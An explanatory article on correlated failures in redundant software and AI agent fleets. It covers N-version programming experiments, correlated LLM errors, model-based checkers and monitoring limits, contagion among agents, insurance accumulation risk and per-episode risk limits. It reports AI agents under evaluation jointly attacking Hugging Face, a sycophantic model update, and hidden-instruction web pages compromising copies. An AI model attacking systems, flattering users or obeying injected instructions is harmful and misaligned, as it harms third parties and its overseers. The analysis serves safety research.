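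Six programs never failed. The average program failed on 702 of the million tests, and the worst on 9,656. The table compares the number of shared failures with the number expected if the programs had failed independently at the same rates.

| Programs failing on the same test | Tests observed | Tests expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| At least 2 | 1,255 | About 127 |
| At least 3 | 704 | About 0.5 |

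Eight programs failed together on each of two tests. Knight and Leveson's formal test used only the first row of the table. The observed count was about 100 standard deviations above the count expected if the programs failed independently, and a difference of 2.33 standard deviations would have been enough to reject independence with 99% confidence.

Voting still helped. Averaged over every possible group of three programs, a majority failed on about 37 tests per million, 19 times fewer than the average single program. If the programs had failed independently, a majority would have failed on only about one test per million.

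About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. In one case, the programs had to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. The points do if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the second possibility. This mistake caused 231 failures in one program and 37 in another, and whenever the second program failed, so did the first. The shared faults that Knight and Leveson had analysed all occurred in programs from both universities, so a common teacher can't explain them. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group, who had worked at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, also made several of the same mistakes as others.

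### The dispute over the experiment

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), an early advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students. They argued that the programmers hadn't followed a disciplined process, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the task was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own experiment, in which six teams wrote a flight control program in six languages. Of the 82 faults the teams removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

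In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA group had counted identical faults, not simultaneous failures. Different faults can cause failures on the same input, and many of the faults behind the shared failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment looked unrelated. The UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the teams less room to differ. Knight and Leveson's students did their own testing before the 200 tests, which were only an entry check for the experiment. Their programs failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates.

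A later study led by NASA also found that programs did not fail independently. It used 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to UCLA's, and one of the critics took part. On average, a single program failed on 0.6% of inputs, and a vote among three programs failed on 0.02%. If the failures had been independent, the vote would have failed on at most about 0.01%. The actual rate may therefore have been only about twice what independence would predict, a far smaller excess than in the first experiment, though rounding makes this estimate rough.

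The critics' objection to the definition of failure is harder to dismiss. Knight and Leveson counted a vote as failed if most of the programs were wrong, even if their wrong outputs differed. One critic argued that a voter would notice such a disagreement and give no wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has failed too. (Counting each of the 241 results separately, as another critic had suggested, gave the same failure counts.)

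The better definition depends on whether the system can safely stop. A Swedish railway system turned its signals red when its two programs disagreed, but an aircraft can't stop in flight. An AI agent can often pause safely when two models disagree, so its most dangerous errors are the ones both models accept.

Knight and Leveson claimed only that the programs didn't fail independently on their one problem. They thought nobody should rely on voting for extremely high reliability, but they didn't conclude that it was useless.

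### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that separate development doesn't produce independent failures if some inputs are harder than others. Imagine all the programs that different programmers might write to one specification. Let θ(x) be the probability that a program chosen at random from this collection fails on input x. If two programs are separate random choices, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over inputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

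P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two programs' failure probabilities gives E[θ]². The variance of θ is zero if all inputs that occur in use are equally difficult, and positive otherwise. When it is positive, the probability that both programs fail together is higher than E[θ]².

Suppose that 0.1% of inputs are hard, that half of all programs fail on each hard input, and that no program fails on the others. A single program then fails with probability 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. Multiplication predicts that two fail together with probability 0.0005², or 2.5 × 10⁻⁷. The true figure is

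0.001 × 0.5² = 2.5 × 10⁻⁴,

which is a thousand times higher. Once one program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the other program has a 50% chance of failing too.

| Programs that must all fail | Probability if independent | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 4 million | 1 in 4,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 billion | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 | 1 in 10³³ | 1 in a million |

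Each additional program only halves the risk, so it would take 20 programs to reach one in a billion.

The same formula applies to Knight and Leveson's results. Two programs chosen at random from their 27 failed together on about 13 tests per million, while multiplying their failure probabilities gives about 0.4 per million. The difference is an estimate of the variance of θ.

A majority vote makes failure more likely on inputs that most voters get wrong, as with repeated votes on a puzzle move. If 60% of programs fail on some input, a majority vote of three randomly chosen programs fails on it about 65% of the time.

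Two safeguards like the programs in the example would fail together on only one in 4,000 ordinary inputs, but an attacker who sends only hard inputs would get past both 25% of the time.

### Deliberately different methods

Separate teams that use the same methods may find the same inputs difficult. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs developed by different methods. If θ_A and θ_B describe the difficulty of each input for methods A and B, then

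P(both fail) = E[θ_A θ_B] = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be difficult for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative. If the inputs that are hard for A are easy for B, the two programs fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood, in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*, reached a similar conclusion from a model of hardware failures under varying conditions.

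In practice, programs built by different methods fail together less often than independent programs would only if their hard inputs overlap very little. Suppose that 0.1% of all inputs are hard for each method, that each method has its own set of hard inputs, and that programs fail on half of the inputs in their method's set, as before.

| Share of A's hard inputs that are also hard for B | Probability that both fail | Compared with independence |
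|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 4,000 | 1,000 times higher |
| 10% | 1 in 40,000 | 100 times higher |
| 1% | 1 in 400,000 | 10 times higher |
| 0.1% | 1 in 4 million | The same |
| None | 0 | Lower |

If two systems share just 1% of their failures, they fail together ten times as often as you would expect from multiplying their failure rates. That is still 100 times less often than if they shared all their failures.

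Mixing methods is a good choice even for a designer who can't tell which one is better. Because E[(θ_A − θ_B)²] can't be negative,

E[θ_A θ_B] ≤ (E[θ_A²] + E[θ_B²]) / 2.

The left side is the risk that both programs in a mixed pair fail. The right side is the average of the risks for an all-A pair and an all-B pair. Mixing methods is therefore at least as safe as picking one at random and using it for both programs.

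Showing how much safer a particular system has become is much harder. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) found clear evidence that diverse programs bring some improvement, but no agreement on how much. They also found no easy way to estimate the actual dependence between the versions, which an assessor has to do.

Cost used to be another obstacle to writing several versions of a program, since N versions cost about N times as much as one. According to The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), language models have made programs so cheap to write that people are experimenting with many versions again. But if one model writes all the versions, they come from a single collection in Eckhardt and Lee's sense, and most of them may fail on inputs that the model tends to handle badly.

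### Language models that choose the same wrong answer

Different companies' language models learn from overlapping text and often use similar designs, so they may get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong.

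| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same answer when both are wrong | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Using models from different companies helped only a little. Other things being equal, two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers 7 percentage points more often on Hugging Face and 2 points more often on Helm. Sharing a base architecture added 8 points on Hugging Face. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions they both missed, which were about 22% of all questions. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement that the two models were related.

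On Helm, accuracy had a larger effect than the company. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often. Better models also make fewer errors, so replacing two mediocre models with two excellent ones can still reduce the total number of shared errors, but a designer should expect the remaining errors to overlap more.

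Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes. Their measure of similarity adjusts for accuracy and uses the probabilities that models assign to every answer option.

Models may give the same wrong answers partly because of the questions themselves. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), 37 models all gave wrong answers to 160 of more than 12,000 questions. If each model had chosen at random among nine wrong options, about 23% of them would have picked the most popular one. On one question, all 37 chose the same wrong answer, and on six others 36 did. A particularly tempting option could explain this, but it could also be that the answer key was mistaken and the models were right.

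Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' résumés matched job descriptions. They then simulated employers who each picked one of these models at random and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers' choices were independent, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview. In the simulation, about 20% got none. Part of this difference is expected, because well-qualified applicants should do well with any employer. Even so, multiplying the 20 rejection rates gives a figure more than 60 times too low.

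### Measuring differences between models

Knowing which company made a model helps little in predicting how it will fail, so a designer needs a more direct way to choose models that fail differently. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to find one for 38 models, including recent ones such as GPT-5.6. They collected 50 answers from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how much one model's answer helped a compression program shorten another's. A large saving suggests that the two models construct text in similar ways. They repeated the measurement with the characters in each answer shuffled, to separate the effect of the characters' order from that of their frequencies.

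They compared this measure with the same models' errors on ten other sets of questions, in subjects such as mathematics and science. For each of the 703 pairs of models, they took the questions that at least one model got wrong and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer. They then corrected for the two models' accuracy and for how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. On the resulting scale, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means the most agreement possible.

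The average score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different ones, a drop of 48%. If chance alone produced matching wrong answers 5% of the time, these pairs would give matching wrong answers about 21% and 13% of the time. Even the most different pairs therefore shared far more errors than they would if they failed independently. Comparing the meaning of the models' answers didn't help identify pairs with fewer shared errors, since the averages were 0.141 for the most similar pairs and 0.139 for the most different.

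The relationship is weak for any one pair. After allowing for accuracy and similarity of meaning, the rank correlation between the compression measure and shared errors averaged −0.22, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. It was negative on all ten sets of questions, but clearly different from zero on only four. Tieman and Markou didn't test whether choosing the most different models makes a combined system more reliable, and their models answered questions without tools or memory.

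### Relying on one model to check another

A model that checks answers by comparing them with its own will miss any error it also makes. Suppose a model and its checker each get 10% of multiple-choice questions wrong, with three wrong options per question. If their errors were independent and random, both would choose the same wrong answer on 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.3%, of questions. If the checker is instead wrong on half of the questions the model gets wrong, and they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, as on Helm, the undetected errors rise to 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 3%, of questions.

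Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to grade others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their correct answers as wrong whenever its own answer was wrong. Goel and colleagues also studied how such judges favour models similar to themselves.

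These studies measured common errors on test questions, not harmful actions, so we can't use them to estimate how often two models would both overlook a danger that occurs once in a million episodes. A checker also doesn't have to solve the whole problem, and recognising a dangerous action may be easier than avoiding one. But on this evidence, designers have no reason to assume that models fail independently, even when they come from different companies.

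A valid bound for a model with a checker has the form

P(harm) ≤ p × m,

where p limits the probability that the model attempts a harmful action, and m limits the probability that the checker misses it, *given that this model has attempted it*. A miss rate measured on a standard set of harmful examples is not m, because the model's own failures may be of a different kind. If p is one in a thousand and the standard miss rate is also one in a thousand, multiplication gives one in a million. If the checker actually misses 10% of this model's harmful actions, the risk is one in 10,000.

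Measuring m directly requires many of the model's own failures. A million random episodes would contain about a thousand harmful attempts. If the checker caught them all, the rule of three would put m below 0.3% and the combined risk below about three in a million. Testing the model and checker together for a million episodes without harm would give the same limit, so measuring them separately doesn't reduce the number of episodes needed. For the three safeguards at the start of this section, confirming that the reviewer misses only one in a thousand of the cases that the other two missed would take about 3,000 such cases. If the claimed rates were right, collecting them would take three billion harmful requests.

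A tester could collect failures faster by weakening the model's refusals, as Angell and colleagues did, provided that the weakened model fails in the same ways as the original. Arguments from the design of the safeguards can't replace failure data. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, concluded that subjective arguments are not strong enough to justify assuming that failures are independent.

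Knight and Leveson suggested looking for shared causes of failure and changing the design to remove them, as hardware engineers do. For an AI agent, one safeguard could be a simple program that blocks every payment above a fixed amount. If the program reads only the amount, text that deceives both the agent and a second language model would have no effect on it. The program will miss other kinds of harm, but it may seldom fail on the same inputs as the models.

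Designers can also require less of any one safeguard. The software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain originally had to fail on no more than one demand in 10,000. A later analysis showed that the plant's risk would still be tolerable if the software failed on one demand in 1,000, and the regulator accepted that figure.

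## Many agents running on one model

Shared faults make a chain of safeguards more likely to let harm through. When agents do separate jobs and one failure is enough to cause harm, shared faults slightly reduce the chance that at least one agent fails, but they can make the whole fleet fail at once. Most real fleets probably fall between the two extremes in the first section, where copies fail independently or only all together.

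### Adding a shared cause to independent failures

Suppose that each of N copies runs one episode. With probability c, a shared cause makes all of them fail. Otherwise, each copy fails independently with probability q. Then

P(a given copy fails) = p = c + (1 − c)q,

P(at least one fails) = 1 − (1 − c)(1 − q)^N,

P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)q^N.

If a million copies each have a one-in-a-million chance p of failing, and a tenth of that risk comes from the shared cause, then the chance c that the shared cause makes every copy fail is one in ten million. The chance q that a given copy fails on its own is about nine in ten million. The chance of at least one failure is about 1 − e^(−0.9), or 59%, compared with 63% if all failures were independent. The average number of failures is still one.

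| Share of the risk from the shared cause | At least one failure | Average number of failures | All million copies fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 1 | 10^(−6,000,000) |
| 10% | 59% | 1 | 1 in 10 million |
| 50% | 39% | 1 | 1 in 2 million |
| 100% | 0.0001% | 1 | 1 in a million |

The middle two columns are nearly the same for both fleets. But if one copy in the second fleet has failed, there is about a 10% chance that every other copy has failed too.

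Reliability engineers call this split the *beta-factor method*. K. N. Fleming introduced it in 1975, and according to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it is perhaps the most common approach across industries. The factor β is the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause, so β is 10% in the second row. Engineers developed the method for redundant equipment, where even a small β greatly raises the chance that all the components fail together. In an example from the course notes *Common Cause Failure*, ten components each fail with probability 1%. If they fail independently, all ten fail together with probability 10⁻²⁰. If β is 1%, the probability is about 10⁻⁴.

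Engineers often have too little data to measure β, so they use a checklist. The one in IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has 37 questions about matters such as physical separation and staff training. The answers lead to a β between 0.5% and 5% for the computers in a safety system, and between 1% and 10% for sensors and for devices such as valves. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the scores seem arbitrary and that nobody has explained them. *An Application of a Modified Beta Factor Method* (Shorthill, Bao and colleagues, 2022) adapts the approach to software in digital control systems. Values for industrial equipment are a poor guide to β for a million copies of one language model, which have far more in common than two pressure sensors do.

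A large fleet doesn't make c easier to measure. Suppose the shared cause can strike once a day and each copy runs one episode a day. Each day, a million copies provide a million trials of q but only one trial of c. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that c is below one in ten million would take 30 million days, or about 82,000 years. In ten years, the fleet in the second row would have about 3,300 separate failures and a 99.96% chance of no common failure, in which case its record would look like that of a fleet with no shared cause.

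The beta-factor method also assumes that the shared cause makes every component fail, but other models let it affect only some of them. If each shared cause made 1% of the copies fail, a β of 10% would mean a one-in-100,000 chance that about 10,000 copies fail at once, instead of a one-in-ten-million chance that all of them do.

### How copies come to fail together

Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the *root cause* of a failure that affects several components from the *coupling factor*, the feature the components share that exposes them all to that cause. Copies of an AI model can be coupled through their weights, updates and inputs, and through the messages they send one another.

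Copies of a model have the same weights, the numbers it learned in training, so they have the same probability of failing on a given input. They don't always fail together, because their tasks differ and their answers are partly random.

Running half of the fleet on a second model weakens this link. Suppose each model has a one-in-ten-million chance of a fault that makes all its copies fail. If the two faults are independent, the chance that the whole fleet fails drops to one in 100 trillion. But the chance that at least half of it fails doubles, to one in five million, because there are now two models that could fail. If a tenth of these faults affect both models, which is plausible given how often different models make the same errors, the chance that the whole fleet fails is still one in 100 million. The second model may also be less reliable. If its copies fail five times as often as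 those of the first, the fleet's average number of failures triples.

An update can introduce the same fault into every copy at almost the same time. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million of them crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many of the crashed computers needed repair by hand. An update can change an AI model just as suddenly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 2025 update that made OpenAI's GPT-4o so agreeable that it reinforced some users' delusions. OpenAI reversed it about a week later.

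Copies may also receive the same input, such as a false news story or a web page with hidden instructions. If an attack succeeds on one attempt in ten and reaches a million copies, it will compromise about 100,000 of them, even though each copy's outcome is random. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) warns that agents belonging to different firms may also arrive at the same strategies, without any agreement between the firms, if they have overlapping training data and similar underlying models.

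Finally, copies can influence one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR reported in August 2026 that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. If each agent had joined such an attack in 1% of runs when tested alone, an evaluator who assumed that the agents acted independently would have expected about 12 participants and considered 700 practically impossible. The number of participants alone doesn't show how much of the common behaviour came from shared weights, a shared task or contact between the agents.

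### Losses that a larger fleet doesn't dilute

An investor can reduce risk by holding many unrelated shares, because their gains and losses partly cancel. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) show why this kind of diversification fails for agents built on one model. The paper is preliminary and gives their own views, not those of the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland or the Federal Reserve Board, where they work.

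In the paper's model, each agent's loss is the sum of a random loss of its own and a shared loss that hits either every agent or none. The measure of risk is *expected shortfall*, here the average loss per agent in the worst 5% of cases. In the paper's example, an agent's own losses average 0.15 and a shared loss of 1 occurs with probability 3%, so the average total loss is 0.18 per agent.

As the fleet grows, the agents' own losses average out to 0.15 in nearly every case. The shared loss doesn't average out. It occurs in 3% of all cases, and these make up three fifths of the worst 5%, so

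expected shortfall = 0.15 + (0.03/0.05) × 1 = 0.75.

In Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, the loss per agent in a bad case settled at about 0.75 and stayed there up to 2,048 agents, the largest fleet they tried. Without the shared loss, it would have fallen toward 0.15. Because the loss per agent stays level, doubling the fleet doubles the total loss in a bad case.

The average loss over the worst 5% of cases is too coarse a measure for very rare shocks. A shared cause with a probability of one in ten million would raise that average by only two millionths of the loss it causes. A regulator concerned about such a shock would have to look at a much smaller set of worst cases.

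Nagaraj and Lee then let the agents respond to one another. If each agent's loss includes a fraction λ of its peers' average loss, the fleet's average loss rises by a factor of 1/(1 − λ). If λ is one half, both the ordinary losses and the shared loss double.

Agents can create a shared risk even when they all run on different models. Suppose λ is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 in a crisis, which has a 3% probability. The average loss is then 0.17 in normal times and 0.375 in a crisis, however many agents there are, and the expected shortfall is 0.29. Using more varied models doesn't help, because the agents' losses rise together only through their influence on one another. Splitting the fleet into groups that don't interact reduces the risk slowly, and only if the groups face separate crises.

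Nagaraj and Lee describe the rise in λ during a crisis as an untested conjecture. The related evidence they cite is mixed. Hansen and Lee (2025) repeated a classic experiment on herding in financial markets, with language models in place of professionals. The models were less inclined to copy others, following their own information in 61% to 97% of decisions, compared with 46% to 51% for the humans. But when instructed to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable.

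### How similarly do models act?

The size of the shared loss in practice depends on how closely real models agree when they are not responding to the facts. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured this agreement for trading decisions in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models the same 64 market scenarios, which varied in the gap between the asset's price and its true value, in recent price movements and in analysts' opinions. They estimated how much of each model's trading was a response to the gap between price and value, then compared the remainder across all 21 pairs of models.

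More capable models had more similar leftovers. In regressions that also allowed for a shared provider, a pair's average capability explained about half of the variation in similarity (48% or 58%, depending on the capability measure). Coming from the same company made no statistically significant difference, but with seven models only a few pairs can share a company, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. The 21 pairs also aren't independent, since each model appears in six of them.

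If N models have leftovers with the same variance σ² and an average correlation ρ between pairs, the variance of their average is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows, but the second doesn't. In the experiment, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010, so ρ was close to one half. Averaging even an unlimited number of these models would therefore leave about half of a single model's variance, hardly less than averaging two independent models would leave.

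Whether such similarity does harm depends on what the models have in common. Ross and colleagues simulated a market for one asset over 100 rounds, in which the asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders bought and sold at random, and the rest were copies of one language model. For all three models tested, the price followed the true value more closely as the share of language-model traders rose. With only language-model traders, the average error was between 1.3 and 2.1. The agents all saw roughly the same correct estimate of the asset's value, so acting alike helped move the price toward that value.

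In another version, every agent received eight comments each round claiming that the estimate was 25% to 30% too high. Now the error *grew* with the share of language-model traders, reaching five to seven times that in a market of random traders. Random traders produced smaller errors because their mistakes cancelled out. The proportion of orders that moved the price toward the true value fell from 100% without the false comments to 68% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the three.

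The title's claim about better models goes somewhat beyond this evidence. The market tests compared only three models, each in a separate market, and ran each false-comment condition three times. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so part of the effect may come from following instructions rather than from poor judgment. Ross and colleagues say that the effects could be larger or smaller in real markets, and that nobody yet knows whether they occur in other fields. They did not test how the results change with the number of agents.

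### When one failure causes others

A shared cause affects many agents directly. An independent failure in one copy can also spread if agents can pass failures to one another. Nagaraj and Lee describe this spread with the *branching ratio*, b, which is the average number of agents each agent can reach, multiplied by the probability that a failure passes to any one of them.

If b is below 1, the outbreak dies out. One failure causes b others on average, those cause b² more, and so on, for a total of

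1 + b + b² + … = 1/(1 − b).

If b is above 1, the outbreak may reach a fixed fraction S of the fleet, however large the fleet is. An agent escapes only if no affected agent passes the failure to it. In a large fleet with random links, the number of such transmissions to a given agent has an average of bS, and the probability that there are none is e^(−bS). Therefore

S = 1 − e^(−bS).

In this model, S is also the probability that a single failure starts a large outbreak.

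| Branching ratio | Chance that one failure starts a large outbreak | Agents affected |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Practically none | 2 on average |
| 0.8 | Practically none | 5 on average |
| 1.2 | 31% | 31% of the fleet in a large outbreak |
| 1.6 | 64% | 64% of the fleet in a large outbreak |
| 2 | 80% | 80% of the fleet in a large outbreak |

Contagion raises the average number of failures, unlike a shared cause that is already part of p. In the earlier fleet of a million copies, each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of failing from causes of its own. If b is 1.2, there is a 27% chance that about 314,000 copies fail, and the average number of failures rises from one to about 84,000. Each copy's total probability of failure is then about 8%. The union bound holds only if p includes failures that come from other copies, so a developer who measured p on one isolated copy would miss nearly all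 of the risk.

Dividing the fleet into separate blocks limits the damage from one initial failure. With a branching ratio of 2, an outbreak can reach 80% of an undivided fleet but only 5% of one divided into 16 equal blocks. Division protects much less against an attacker who can start an outbreak in several blocks at once.

The blocks also have to stop every kind of contact. Nagaraj and Lee distinguish technical faults, which spread through shared tools and credentials, from persuasion, where one agent sends text that convinces another to take a harmful action. In one of their examples, the branching ratio is 0.8 for technical faults and 0.4 for persuasion. Each is too low to cause a large outbreak alone, but together they add up to 1.2, which is high enough. Adding them assumes that a persuaded agent can also pass on the technical fault. If it can pass on only the text, whether a large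 outbreak is possible depends on the larger ratio, and 0.8 is too low.

### What monitoring can and cannot prevent

Nagaraj and Lee's strongest claim is that monitoring during operation cannot reduce the probability of an irreversible catastrophe. For example, with a constant hazard rate of 0.1% per year, the probability of a catastrophe within ten years is about 1%, however many monitors the operator uses.

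Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that their argument rests on two assumptions, which already contain most of the conclusion. The first is that the harmful action is instantaneous, so a monitor learns of it only when it is complete. The second is that the hazard rate depends only on which actions the agent is able to take, so nothing that monitors or operators do during operation affects it. If an action takes some time to become irreversible, a fast enough monitor can reduce the risk.

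Designers can create such a delay, for example by holding every large payment for a day. Nagaraj and Lee count this as prevention, along with taking away an agent's access to a dangerous tool. Their example is a trading firm that caps order size at the gateway to the exchange, because a review after the trade comes too late. A guardrail that checks each action before it happens also affects the hazard rate, so their result doesn't rule out the guardrails described earlier. The result also doesn't apply if an agent spends an hour on visible preparations and an operator shuts it down.

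Like staged deployment, monitoring can limit how many harms follow the first, but not when a shared cause makes every copy act in the same second.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any one foundation model (a general-purpose model on which many products run) before problems occur. The strength of this case depends on the probability of a shared failure, which they don't estimate. They warn that all their numbers are illustrative, with none taken from a real deployment or market, and that measuring the real values is the main unsolved problem.

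### How insurers treat accumulated losses

Insurers have a financial interest in the probability of a shared failure. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million because an AI agent fails. The expected cost is $100 million a year. If the failures are independent, the cost will exceed about $130 million only once in a thousand years. If a tenth of each firm's risk comes from a fault in a model they all use, the expected cost is still $100 million, but about once in a thousand years all 10,000 firms will claim together, costing the insurer $10 billion. An insurer that had charged each firm its expected loss plus a modest margin would go bankrupt that year.

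Insurers call this build-up of connected losses *accumulation risk*. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the foundation models for more than 80% of deployments. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in this market.) They also say that one provider's failure might not affect every customer, because each provider runs several models with different weaknesses, most application developers keep a backup from another provider, and companies often fix new vulnerabilities quickly. Researchers have demonstrated attacks that could spread across many agents, but Trout and colleagues know of none that has caused a major loss.

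Insurers currently control accumulation risk mainly by capping the payout on each policy at tens of millions of dollars and by excluding some shared causes, such as a large outage at a model provider. In the example, excluding faults in the shared model would reduce the insurer's expected cost to $90 million. The insurer would no longer risk a $10 billion loss in a single year, because the 10,000 firms would bear that loss themselves.

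Many insurance policies neither explicitly cover nor exclude AI. An insurer may therefore owe money for an agent's mistake under a policy for cyberattacks or professional negligence, without having charged for the risk or counted how many customers use the same model. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products, endorsements and exclusions, and concluded that dependence on a few foundation models is the clearest new problem for insurers. The comparison relies mostly on what insurers say publicly, which may differ from what they would pay under their contracts. The paper also cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the *Financial Times* that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one company, but could not readily price a model provider's mistake that causes "a systemic, correlated,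 aggregated risk".

Insurers that cover hurricanes and earthquakes face the same difficulty and use catastrophe models, which estimate how much a single event would cost across all their policies. Trout and colleagues want similar models for AI that estimate the losses to expect once in 100 or 250 years. Such models would require data that nobody collects systematically, such as what share of agents rely on the same models, cloud services and tools. For losses too large for ordinary insurers, they suggest a mutual insurer for AI developers, catastrophe bonds and government guarantees. Investors in catastrophe bonds earn a high return but lose their money if a specified disaster occurs, which spreads part of the loss beyond the insurance industry.

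## Working back from a yearly limit to a limit per action

Insurance pays for losses after they happen. To keep a catastrophe improbable, a developer or regulator has to decide how much risk is acceptable in a year and work back to a limit for each use.

For the most popular AI assistants, that limit is extremely strict. In September 2026, OpenAI put the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at 1.2 billion, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ, in *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). If each of them has ten conversations or tasks a week, the number of episodes is

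1.2 × 10⁹ × 10 × 52 ≈ 6.2 × 10¹¹ per year.

Suppose a regulator accepts a 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000) probability that the assistant causes at least one catastrophe in a year. By the union bound, the developer can meet this limit by keeping the probability for each episode below

10⁻⁴ / (6.2 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶.

The table divides the same budget further. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

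| Quantity | Value | Basis | Resulting limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly users | 1.2 billion | OpenAI's figure | |
| Episodes per user per week | 10 | Assumption | |
| Acceptable risk per year | 10⁻⁴ | Assumption | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per episode |
| Actions per episode | 20 | Assumption | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ per action |
| Years that the 10⁻⁴ has to cover | 10 | Assumption | 8 × 10⁻¹⁹ per action |
| Developers of equal size who share it | 5 | Assumption | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ per action |

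The last two rows also assume that use stays constant, but it has already grown. ChatGPT had a little over 900 million weekly users in February 2026. With a fixed yearly limit, that growth lowered the limit per episode by about a quarter in seven months.

The limit of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per episode is about six million times stricter than the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for a catastrophic failure condition on an airliner. A factor of about 6,000 comes from exposure, since the assistant runs 620 billion episodes a year and airliners fly about 100 million hours. The remaining factor of 1,000 comes from the stricter yearly limit. A single failure condition at the aviation limit would occur about once in ten years across all airliners, while the assistant may cause a catastrophe only once in 10,000 years. By the rule of three, showing that the assistant meets its limit would take 30,000 years of use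 at the present rate without a catastrophe.

### Numerical limits proposed for AI

British nuclear regulators also use the figure of 10⁻⁴. They treat the risk of death from a nuclear plant as unacceptable above 10⁻⁴ per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 10⁻⁶, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). These limits concern the death of an individual, so a limit for catastrophes that kill thousands should arguably be stricter.

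*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviews how other industries set such limits. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, the acceptable probability ranges from 10⁻⁶ a year, for transporting dangerous substances in Britain, to 10⁻¹¹, for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The paper doesn't propose a figure for AI, but it explains how to choose one.

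One recommendation is for regulators to decide first which harms a limit covers, because a limit that covers fewer kinds of harm has to be stricter. American rocket launches used to have three separate limits of 30 in a million each, for explosive debris, toxic gas and blast. The FAA replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million, about the sum of the three. The period a limit covers also matters. Twelve months would fit a company's planning cycle but would miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

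Stuart Russell, a computer scientist and co-author of a standard textbook on AI, said in testimony quoted by PC Gamer that the risk of human extinction people would accept as reasonable is "closer to 1 in 100 million per year". The table applies his figure and the others to the assistant.

| Yearly limit | Used or proposed for | Limit per episode for the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | Individual death from a British nuclear plant, unacceptable above this | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
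| 10⁻⁶ | Individual death from a British nuclear plant, broadly acceptable below this | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| 10⁻⁸ | Human extinction (Russell) | 1.6 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1,000 deaths at Swiss installations and tunnels | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ |

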